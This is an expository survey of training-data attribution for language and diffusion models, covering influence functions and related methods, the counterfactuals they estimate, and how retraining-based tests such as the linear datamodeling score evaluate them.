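# How training-data attribution has been tested on language and diffusion models, and what the tests can show

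## What attribution estimates and what a test of it consists of

Training-data attribution gives each example in a model's training set a score for how much it contributed to something the model does, such as answering a question correctly or drawing a picture in a certain style. Researchers use the scores to explain outputs, to find mislabelled or harmful data and to choose better data for the next model. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the scores could also be a basis for crediting or paying the people who supplied the data. Most attribution methods estimate what would have happened if the training set had been different. The direct way to check an estimate is to retrain the model on the changed data. This is practical for a small classifier but takes too much compute for a large language model, so researchers have devised various other checks.

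A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. A diffusion model generates images. It is trained to predict the random noise that has been mixed into pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Both kinds of model store what they have learned in numbers called parameters, and a model can have from millions to many billions of them.

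Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For a language model, the loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the document. For a diffusion model, it is usually the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite the gradient. Pretraining is the first, long run on a broad collection of data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised set, often with low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the network and trained while the original parameters stay fixed.

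### Query, measurement and score

A training example is whatever unit receives a score, such as a picture, a sentence or a web page. The query is the output or test example being traced to the training data. The measurement is a number computed from the model for that query. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the loss, the margin between right and wrong answers, and the log probability as common choices. An attribution method takes the query and the training set and returns one score per training example.

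In a typical case from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), the prompt is "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the completion is "USA". Together they form the query. The loss on "USA" can serve as the measurement, and the training examples are 365 million passages of web text.

Most methods try to estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the measurement changes when the model is retrained without one example. Computing it for every example requires retraining the model once per example. The result also varies by chance, because two runs on identical data start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. Bae and colleagues therefore define the target as an average over many runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix every random choice and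 study how one particular model would have turned out without the example. There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that the leave-one-out effect is a well-defined target for neural networks.

### The influence-function formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into deep learning a tool from robust statistics that estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Suppose training has reached the parameters with the lowest average loss. There the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Raise the weight of one example z by a small amount ε and they no longer cancel, so the best parameters shift until they do. To first order the shift is −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the curvature of the average training loss. Removing z from a set of n examples means ε = −1/n. Multiplying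 the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on the query q gives the estimate:

change in query loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The training gradient, ∇L(z), determines how a gradient step on z changes the parameters. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, while an outlier with a high loss can have a very large one.

The curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse converts the gradient of the loss on z into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if z were removed. They would move less in directions where the loss is steeply curved than where it is flat, because moving them would raise the loss on the other examples more. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points.

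The query gradient, ∇L(q), converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss. The gradient of any other measurement can replace it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) gives the formula for diffusion models with the same three factors.

A positive value means that removing z would raise the query's loss, so z supported the model's behaviour. Many papers write the formula with a minus sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to z instead of removing it. Most also drop the factor 1/n, which is the same for every example and so does not change the ranking.

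A model with a single parameter illustrates the arithmetic. The parameter is the mean of ten training numbers and equals 4. The query is the number 3 and the loss is the squared error, so the query's loss is (4 − 3)² = 1. Removing one of the ten numbers, a 6, lowers the mean to 34/9, or about 3.78, and the query's loss to about 0.605, a change of −0.395. In the formula, the query gradient is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2, the curvature is 2, and the training gradient for the 6 is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. Multiplying the two gradients and dividing by the curvature gives −4. Dividing that by the ten training numbers gives an estimated change of −0.40, very close to the actual −0.395.

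Now suppose one of the ten numbers is 13. Removing it brings the mean to 3 and the query's loss to zero, a change of −1.0. The training gradient is 2 × (4 − 13) = −18 and the estimate is −1.8, which is impossible because a squared error of 1 cannot fall by more than 1. The formula's estimate of how far the mean moves is nearly right, at −0.9 against a true −1.0. The error arises in the last step, which assumes the query's loss keeps falling as steeply as it does at 4, although the loss flattens out as the mean approaches 3.

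Neural networks are harder to handle because they rarely have one best set of parameters, and training usually stops before reaching any. Researchers therefore take the gradients at the final parameters and replace H with an approximation that is easier to invert. They add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal to ensure that it has an inverse. Size is also an obstacle, since H has a billion rows and a billion columns for a model with a billion parameters.

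### The methods under test

Gradient similarity compares the query's gradient with the training example's, by dot product or by the angle between them, without accounting for curvature. In the ten-number example, omitting the curvature would multiply every score by the same constant. With many parameters, it can change the ranking because the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others.

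EK-FAC influence functions keep the curvature in compressed form. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) treat each layer separately and build its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. They then re-estimate the curvature along each of the resulting directions, which is the "eigenvalue correction" that the E stands for.

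LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, shrinks gradients by projecting a layer's inputs and output gradients to a few dimensions before multiplying them, so it never has to hold the full gradient in memory. It saves the small gradients to disk once and reuses them for every later query. This avoids recomputing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus, which costs roughly as much as one pass of training, often more than a million dollars by Choe and colleagues' estimate.

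TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It then averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues designed it as a less compute-intensive substitute for datamodels. Datamodels are regressions, fitted on thousands of retrained models, that predict a model's output from which training examples it was trained on.

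TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues, is designed for pretraining corpora. It divides each component of a gradient by the typical size that the optimiser recorded for it, projects the result to about 65,000 dimensions, corrects for curvature and scales every gradient to length one. The curvature correction uses the queries as well as the training data, which reduces the influence of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. The scaling prevents examples with very large gradients from ranking first for every query.

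*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn. This method estimates how much the query's loss fell during training whenever the model trained on a given example, rather than the effect of removing that example. It takes the dot product of the query's and the example's loss gradients at several saved checkpoints, multiplies each product by the learning rate and adds up the results.

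Some methods differentiate the final measurement back through the whole sequence of training updates. They therefore account for the optimiser and for when each example appeared, and they do not require convergence or a unique optimum. A naive implementation has to store every intermediate state. SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, instead divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each; six checkpoints were enough in their experiments. MAGIC computes the exact derivative for one fixed run.

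Attribution for diffusion models also requires deciding how to handle noise, because the gradient depends on how much noise the image contains. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) averages the gradient over all noise levels for most of the methods it compares. Journey TRAK, a variant of TRAK, instead attributes the partly generated image at a given step to training data.

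Two baselines use no gradients. BM25, a text-search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, without using the model. Representation similarity compares the network's internal activations on the query and on the training example. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes representation similarity because it takes little compute. If a gradient method cannot beat these two baselines on some task, its extra computation is hard to justify there.

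### The choices that make up a test

A result about attribution holds for a particular setting, meaning a combination of training data, model size, training stage, queries, ground truth and metric. Three settings from the literature, including one from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), differ in all six.

| Choice | Park and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
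|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | QNLI, pairs of a question and a sentence that may answer it | C4, English web text of 160 billion tokens | Documents about invented functions and rules |
| Model | BERT-base, a small text classifier | Language models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters |
| Stage | Fine-tuning | Pretraining | Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters |
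| Query | A held-out pair | A factual prompt with its correct completion | A question about an invented fact, in new wording |
| Ground truth | Models retrained on random halves of the data | Passages that support the fact; separately, the effect of one extra training step | The documents that teach the invented fact |
| Metric | Rank correlation of predicted and actual outputs | Rank of the first supporting passage and success within the top ten; change in the answer's probability | Share of a fact's N documents among the N top-ranked |

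The training stage determines which data can receive a score. A test on a fine-tuned model normally ranks only the fine-tuning examples. If the model already knew a fact from pretraining, the document responsible may not be among the candidates, which is why Yu and colleagues invent their facts. The size of the pool also matters, because finding one sentence among 300 is a different task from finding it among millions. Some studies of pretraining score only a sample of the corpus. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), for example, samples five million sentences.

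The same method can also be run in different ways under one name. Sindlinger and colleagues leave the optimiser correction out of TrackStar. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) has 30 models available for averaging EK-FAC scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but only ten on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

The ground truth varies most. Researchers have used:

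- the change in the measurement after retraining without a single example;
- the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, which the scores have to predict (the linear datamodeling score);
- the change after retraining without the top-ranked examples, or without every example that has a chosen property;
- the change in a target's probability after one extra training step on a retrieved example (the tail-patch score);
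- a slower and more exact calculation of the quantity that a method approximates;
- documents that a person or another model has labelled as stating the queried fact (fact tracing);
- documents that teach an invented fact, which the model cannot have learned elsewhere;
- training examples of the same class as the query, or harmful examples planted among harmless ones;
- success at a practical job, such as the data selection and toxicity filtering that Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) include in *DATE-LM*;
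- for image models, a picture on which researchers have fine-tuned an existing model, so that they know one source of its new outputs.

Retraining measures a document's effect on the model, which a label of the document's contents may not reflect. For example, a passage may state a fact that the model had already learned from a hundred others, so removing the passage might change little. Bae and colleagues warn that the link between practical tasks and the effect of removing data is often unclear. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is weaker than any test on the list. Park and colleagues point out that two pictures can look alike even if one had little effect on how the model treats the other.

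The metric determines which errors count. In the ten-number example, the estimates of −0.40 for the 6 and −1.8 for the 13 are in the right order, so their rank correlation would be perfect even though the second is off by 80 per cent. Recall among the top ten leaves out every score below tenth place, including those of examples that worked against the model's answer.

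## Theory: which counterfactual a score can predict

The measured effect of removing a training example depends on how the model is retrained and how the results are compared. Retraining can start from fresh random parameters or from the trained ones, and its length can vary. The comparison can use single runs or averages over many. If other examples contain the same information, the effect also depends on whether they stay in the training set. For neural networks, these choices can lead to very different results, so a method that estimates one result well may do poorly in a test that takes another as ground truth.

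### Starting from scratch or staying near the trained model

Influence functions agree well with leave-one-out retraining for models whose loss has a single lowest point, such as regularised logistic regression. For neural networks the agreement is often poor. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

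- The warm-start gap. Ordinary retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts.
- The proximity gap. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap. Training usually stops early. Further training without the example would also improve the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the removal.
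- Linearisation error. The formula extends a straight line from the trained parameters, although the true response curves.
- Solver error. Software only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

Bae and colleagues call a difference between two targets a "gap" and an inaccuracy in a calculation an "error". To measure the three gaps and two errors, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's outputs on the training data moved at each stage. All five were small for logistic regression. In the neural networks, including a two-layer language model trained on newspaper text, the gaps outweighed the errors. The non-convergence gap was the largest in the language model.

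If one accepts the three gaps as part of the target, the quantity that remains is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of an example z from n examples, it gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ stands for the trained parameters, f(θ, xᵢ) for the model's output on training example i, and λ for the damping. The first term penalises changes to the model's existing predictions. The second rewards a higher loss on z, which undoes z's share of the training. The third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, defined for a new output y and an old output yₛ as

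Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. For the squared error it is simply the squared difference between the new and old predictions. It equals zero when the predictions stay the same, so the trained parameters count as optimal before the removal even if training stopped early.

Suppose training on the ten numbers from the previous section, whose mean is 4, stops when the parameter has only come down to 5. Removing a 6 and training to the end brings the parameter to 3.78, a move of −1.22, most of which comes from finishing the training. The proximal Bregman response, without damping, is the value of θ that minimises (θ − 5)² − (1/10)(θ − 6)², which is 4.89, a move of −0.11. The influence formula gives −0.10, which is close to this response and far from the −1.22 produced by retraining.

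Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the linear correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
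| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero, but the difference from the last column is large. Rank correlations with the response varied more, from 0.52 for LeNet to 0.99 for two of the networks.

Grosse and colleagues adopted this target for large language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the proximal Bregman response rather than as an approximation to retraining. The formula is exact only for a very small change in an example's weight. Removing the example entirely still introduces linearisation error, which Bae and colleagues found rose sharply as they removed larger shares of the data.

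Bae and colleagues propose the response as a gold standard for testing influence approximations. Computing it takes less computation than retraining from scratch, since the optimisation starts at the trained parameters and, in their experiments, ran for half as many passes over the data. Testing against the response can show whether shortcuts in the curvature or the matrix inversion make the approximation less accurate. The test favours influence functions over methods that estimate something else, because the response includes the assumptions of influence functions. It also can't show whether the model would have behaved differently without the example, since the scores in the table that match the response almost perfectly barely match the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that this mismatch matters little for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It matters more if the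 scores are used to decide who deserves credit, where people want to know what the model would have lacked without a particular contribution.

### Averages, single runs and distributions

Since training also depends on chance, part of any measured effect does not come from the data at all. Let f be the measurement after one run on a given dataset, m its average over all possible runs, and f̂ a method's prediction. The prediction error is

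f̂ − f = (f̂ − m) + (m − f)

and its square is

(f̂ − m)² + 2(f̂ − m)(m − f) + (m − f)²

Now average over runs. The factor f̂ − m is the same in every run, and m − f averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − m)² + variance of f

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first part reducible error, which a better method can bring to zero, and the second irreducible error, which depends only on the training procedure.

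Suppose, for example, that the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that removing one document raises the average loss by 0.01. A method that predicts this increase exactly will still be off by about 0.3 on a typical run. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.005, a researcher would need 7,200 runs with the document and 7,200 without it.

Averaging over runs makes the target stable, but the target then describes the training procedure rather than any particular model. MAGIC instead fixes every random choice and predicts the outcome of a single run, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. They remove an example by setting its weight in the loss to zero, so that every other example keeps its place. The variance is then zero, and all the remaining error is reducible. The result holds only for that run, since the same document could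 matter more or less under another seed. This target is suited to investigating an output of a deployed model. For deciding whether to license a dataset for the next model, the average is more useful, and it can be predicted by averaging single-model predictions over many seeds.

In some training procedures, even with the seed fixed, a slight change in an example's weight changes the final model erratically. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no method that adds up scores for individual examples can work in such cases, and that the training procedure often must first be made smoother.

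In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in practice. They treated a trained network as a random draw from a distribution over parameters, which means the leave-one-out effect also has a distribution. They trained small image classifiers on 150 images of digits or 500 images from CIFAR-10, and took 50 model samples with each training image and 50 without it (five late checkpoints from each of ten runs). For every pair of a training and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

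When the initial parameters varied, the p-value of the actual leave-one-out effect averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, above the 0.05 that researchers usually want. Fixing the initial parameters and varying only the order of the data lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.487. With the initial parameters fixed, the average on the digits rose with model complexity, from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer with low-rank adapters. The calculation probably understates the noise, because it counts all 2,500 pairings of the 50 models with the 50 others as separate observations even though many pairings share models.

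Nguyen and colleagues also compared average scores with average leave-one-out effects on the digits and found no correlation for any method they tried, including influence functions and gradient similarity. They advise researchers to use and test attribution only on pairs with little noise, which were rare but appeared in most of their experiments.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same kind of result: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." If noise dominates the measured effects, even a perfect method will correlate weakly with them. When the true effects vary between examples as much as the noise does, a perfect method reaches a correlation of about 0.71 with the measured effects. When the variance of the noise is nine times that of the true effects, it reaches 0.32. The methods in the digit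 experiment could therefore have been right about the averages despite the missing correlation, but the experiment gives no evidence that they were.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution of a measurement over training runs. A test can then compare distributions by their mean, variance, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The choice changes which examples count as influential. In a small regression task with one input variable, removing one training point had the largest effect on the average prediction. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, the researchers used influence functions to pick out images whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement, and retraining confirmed the reduction.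 They note that the linear datamodeling score would miss such changes in variance because it compares only means.

They report that common methods approximate the distribution after leave-one-out removal well. This is limited evidence, because removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution, so predicting no change would also come close. The regression on concrete strength is more informative because they removed a larger subset, and the predicted distribution was closer to the retrained one than the original was.

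The same paper justifies influence functions without assuming a unique optimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, as training goes on, the derivative taken through every training step approaches the influence formula plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In the concrete task, the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays suitably and that training settles quickly enough into a local minimum. It also covers only infinitesimal changes in weight, so a full removal could still lead a run to a different minimum. Language models generally stop training well short of such a minimum, and whether the result helps there has to be tested by experiment.

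### Groups of examples

Suppose two web pages state the same obscure fact, and a model needs only one of them to learn it. The loss on a question about the fact is 1.0 if the training data include at least one of the pages and 4.0 if they include neither. Removing either page alone leaves the loss at 1.0, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both raises the loss by 3.0. A method that predicted every leave-one-out effect perfectly would therefore give both pages a score of zero, even though the model learned the fact from them.

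A test on random subsets gives a different result. If each page has a 50 per cent chance of being in the training data, the loss averages 1.0 with the first page and 2.5 without it, so each page gets a score of 1.5 and the two scores add up to the full 3.0. If each page has a 90 per cent chance of being included, the average loss without the first page is only 1.3, and each page scores 0.3. The size of the subsets is therefore part of what defines the target. Subset size also limits what a test can detect. If ten pages state the fact, only about one in a thousand random halves of the data lacks them all.

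Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the case of identical copies in linear regression. If the training set contains c copies of an example, then

effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

The example's leverage, h, measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on its own label. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. As the leverage approaches 0.5, the ratio grows without limit, and the regression behaves like the model with the two web pages. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which two examples each have a large effect in the same direction when removed alone, but removing the second after the first undoes part of the first removal's effect.

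Both cause problems for the top-k removal test. The highest-scoring examples may not form the most influential set, and Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen in linear regression even when the scores are exact leave-one-out effects. An adaptive procedure removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. The sets it found were more influential in regression, classification and a small neural network. It still fails in the copies example when some other point has the largest individual effect, because it removes that point first and cannot put it back.

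Hu and colleagues also ask whether a high linear datamodeling score reflects better attribution or only a closer fit to the assumption that the effects of training examples add up. The criticism is fair for redundant or interacting examples. The score is still informative, because the measurements come from retrained models and a method cannot predict them well if effects are far from additive on the subsets used for retraining.

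The influence formula is additive because it uses the same curvature whichever examples are removed. A Newton step recalculates the curvature without the removed examples. In the example of the ten numbers, where the optimal parameter is 4, removing a 13 changes the mean by −1.0, but the influence estimate was −0.9. That estimate is the gradient, −18, divided by the total curvature, 20, to which each number contributes 2. Without the 13, the curvature is 18, so the Newton step gives −18/18, which is exactly the true change of −1.0. However, this method requires a new matrix inversion for each set of examples one might remove.

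Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how the errors grow. They studied logistic regression with d parameters, n normally distributed examples and k random removals, where both k and d are much smaller than √n. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step in the parameters grows as kd/n². The average gap between the two estimates grows as

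(k^1.5 · d^0.5 + k^0.5 · d^1.5) / n²

When the number of parameters d is much larger than the number of removed examples k, the influence error exceeds the Newton error by a factor of roughly √(d/k), or about ten for one removal and 100 parameters. The proof assumes a convex loss and far more examples than parameters, and large networks often meet neither condition. Still, it shows that influence estimates can be less accurate than necessary even when the loss is convex and random seeds play no role.

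A correction that takes less computation adds up separate Newton steps for the individual examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) tested this on logistic regressions for images, text and sound, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect, while the corrected scores stayed close to it. In these models the correction multiplies each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. If all examples need similar factors, the uncorrected scores are too small but in the right order, which explains why influence functions often do well on rank correlation. In one task, separating cats from dogs, the factors differed so much between ways of choosing the subsets that the uncorrected scores also got the order wrong. The corrected scores are still additive, so in the example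 with two copies and a leverage of 0.4, they would predict that removing both copies has twice the effect of removing one, when it actually has six times the effect.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different step by accounting for the curvature of the query's loss as the parameters move, which adds a term for every pair of removed examples. For the 13 among the ten numbers, the extra term is +0.81, so the estimated change in the loss goes from −1.8 to −0.99, close to the true −1.0. Across six combinations of datasets and models, up to a small image network, the corrected estimate tracked the results of removing groups and retraining substantially better than the plain sum did.

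Prediction can still be possible when training examples interact. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result by Gunn from the same year. If training is stable, meaning that high-order interactions between examples shrink quickly, a limited number of training runs is enough to estimate the effects of removing many arbitrary subsets with guaranteed accuracy. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. This is a serious obstacle when developers have the budget to train a model only once.

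### Reading a low score on a retraining test

Low agreement with retraining can mean that a method computes its own target badly, or that its target differs from the one in the test. Some checks can help identify the cause. If agreement improves when researchers average more retrained models, noise was lowering it. If a method matches the proximal Bregman response but not retraining from scratch, it computes its target well, but that target differs from the test's. If it predicts the effect of removing single examples but not groups, the likely cause is interaction between examples. High agreement is easier to interpret, because random noise in the retrained models tends to lower a correlation and seldom produces a strong one across many queries.

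None of this theory gives the size of the effects in a real language model. The sharpest error rates apply to convex losses, and the noise measurements above come from image classifiers trained on at most a few hundred images. Sindlinger and colleagues list damping, retraining noise and missed group effects as reasons why influence functions might fail on language models. They respond by removing every sentence with a chosen property and retraining. Removing a whole group can produce an effect large enough to stand out from the noise, and leaves no duplicates behind if the filter catches them all.

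## Language models retrained on random subsets of their data

Removing a single document often changes a language model less than a new random seed does. Removing a random half of the documents has a larger effect, and researchers can repeat this with many different halves to test whether an attribution method predicts which of the resulting models do well on a given query. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how closely the method's predicted ranking of these models matches their actual ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom credit the score to the 2022 paper that introduced datamodels and to Park and colleagues' 2023 paper on TRAK.

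### How to calculate the score

For one query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and take the measurement for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the measurements.

Let τᵢ be the score of example i, Sⱼ the j-th subset and Mⱼ the measurement after training on that subset. Then

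Pⱼ = sum of τᵢ over all examples i in Sⱼ

LDS = ρ( (P₁, …, Pₘ), (M₁, …, Mₘ) )

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. It equals 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and it lies near 0 if they are unrelated. When no list contains ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (m(m² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset j. The measurement has to rise as the model gets better at the query, as the log probability of the right answer does, so researchers who use a loss reverse its sign. They usually repeat the calculation for dozens or hundreds of queries and report the average.

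Suppose a training set has four documents, A to D, with scores 3, 1, 0 and −1. Six models, each trained on two of the documents, give these results:

| Training pair | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Rank after retraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A and C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B and D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
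| C and D | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.886.

The LDS scores only the order of the predictions, so it does not test whether the predicted effects are the right size. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against actual losses, the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the chart.

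### GPT-2 trained on half of Wikipedia extracts

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on WikiText-103. This collection of Wikipedia articles yields 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens. They drew 100 random halves of the data, trained five models on each half (500 in total) and averaged the five measurements. They used 487 held-out sequences as queries. Their method, LoRIF, stores each compressed gradient as a product of thin matrices, so it can use gradients with more dimensions than LoGra can.

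| Method | LDS | Time to score all queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

LoGra and gradient similarity used projections of the same size in this test. The main difference between them is LoGra's curvature correction, which raised the score more than fivefold. TrackStar scales gradients to equal length, which discards information about how large each document's effect is. That probably matters when the test adds up the effects.

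Even EK-FAC's score is modest, since a correlation of 0.394 corresponds to about 16 per cent of the variance in the ranks. Noise that remained after averaging five runs per subset may explain part of the gap between this score and a perfect correlation.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a much smaller collection. Instead of retraining models for the LDS, they used results that the developers of Kronfluence, a software package for EK-FAC, had already published from fine-tuning on 100 random halves of the data. EK-FAC again did best among the methods that can run on models with billions of parameters.

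Their own method compresses each gradient, then keeps only the sign of each remaining coordinate and one number per layer for the overall size. With 384 kilobytes per training example, it came close to K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction), which used full gradients of 162 megabytes. With 96 kilobytes, it beat every rival compression method using 1,536 kilobytes. Predicting the order of the retrained models evidently requires only a small part of the information in a gradient, as long as the compression keeps the right directions.

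### Pretraining on billions of tokens

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) applied the LDS to larger pretrained models. They trained four models on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens using nanochat, an open recipe for small language models. For each model, they used 256 subsets of the data and 500 held-out queries.

STRIDE works on the model's activations and needs no gradients of individual training examples. For each of many subsets, it learns a small correction to the frozen model's output that improves the model on that subset and changes little elsewhere. Applying each correction to a query shows how much that subset would help. STRIDE then searches for a short list of training examples that explains these effects, assuming that only a few examples matter for any one query. In the pretraining tests, the list typically contained about 55 of more than a million examples.

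| Method | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep, a learned text encoder | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE, a general text encoder | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF, word matching | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Representation similarity | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |

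All of these scores are low. GTE and TF-IDF compare texts without using the trained model, yet GTE nearly matched LoGra on the three smaller models and beat it on the largest. A correlation of 0.11 in this test therefore does not prove that a method has found anything specific to the model.

Training the largest model once takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Repeating that 256 times to produce the ground truth would take roughly three years on one H100 processor, the hardware that Dagli and colleagues list for their experiments. The subsets were therefore probably much smaller than the corpus, or the training runs much shorter than full pretraining. Either would make the scores weaker evidence about pretraining than a reader would infer from the token counts.

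Dagli and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on four collections of instructions and answers. LoGra's LDS was 0.069 on Alpaca, 0.102 on Tulu, 0.133 on FLAN and 0.248 on SafeRLHF. The SafeRLHF score is based on only five subsets. A random ordering of five subsets has a 1 in 120 chance of being right, and all 500 queries share the same five, so averaging over queries may not reduce the effect of chance much. Word matching scored 0.249 on SafeRLHF, about the same as LoGra.

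### Differentiating through the training run

The scores above come from methods that approximate the effect of removing data. MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates exactly, for one fixed training run, how the query's measurement would respond to a tiny change in each weight.

The calculation runs backwards through training, starting with the derivative of the measurement with respect to the final parameters. At the last training step, the algorithm reloads the model's state and the examples used in that step. It then computes how the weights of those examples affected the measurement through this step, and how the state before the step affected it. It uses the second result to repeat the calculation for the previous step. When it reaches the beginning of training, it adds up each example's contributions across all steps to get that example's score. Storing every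 intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest when it needs them.

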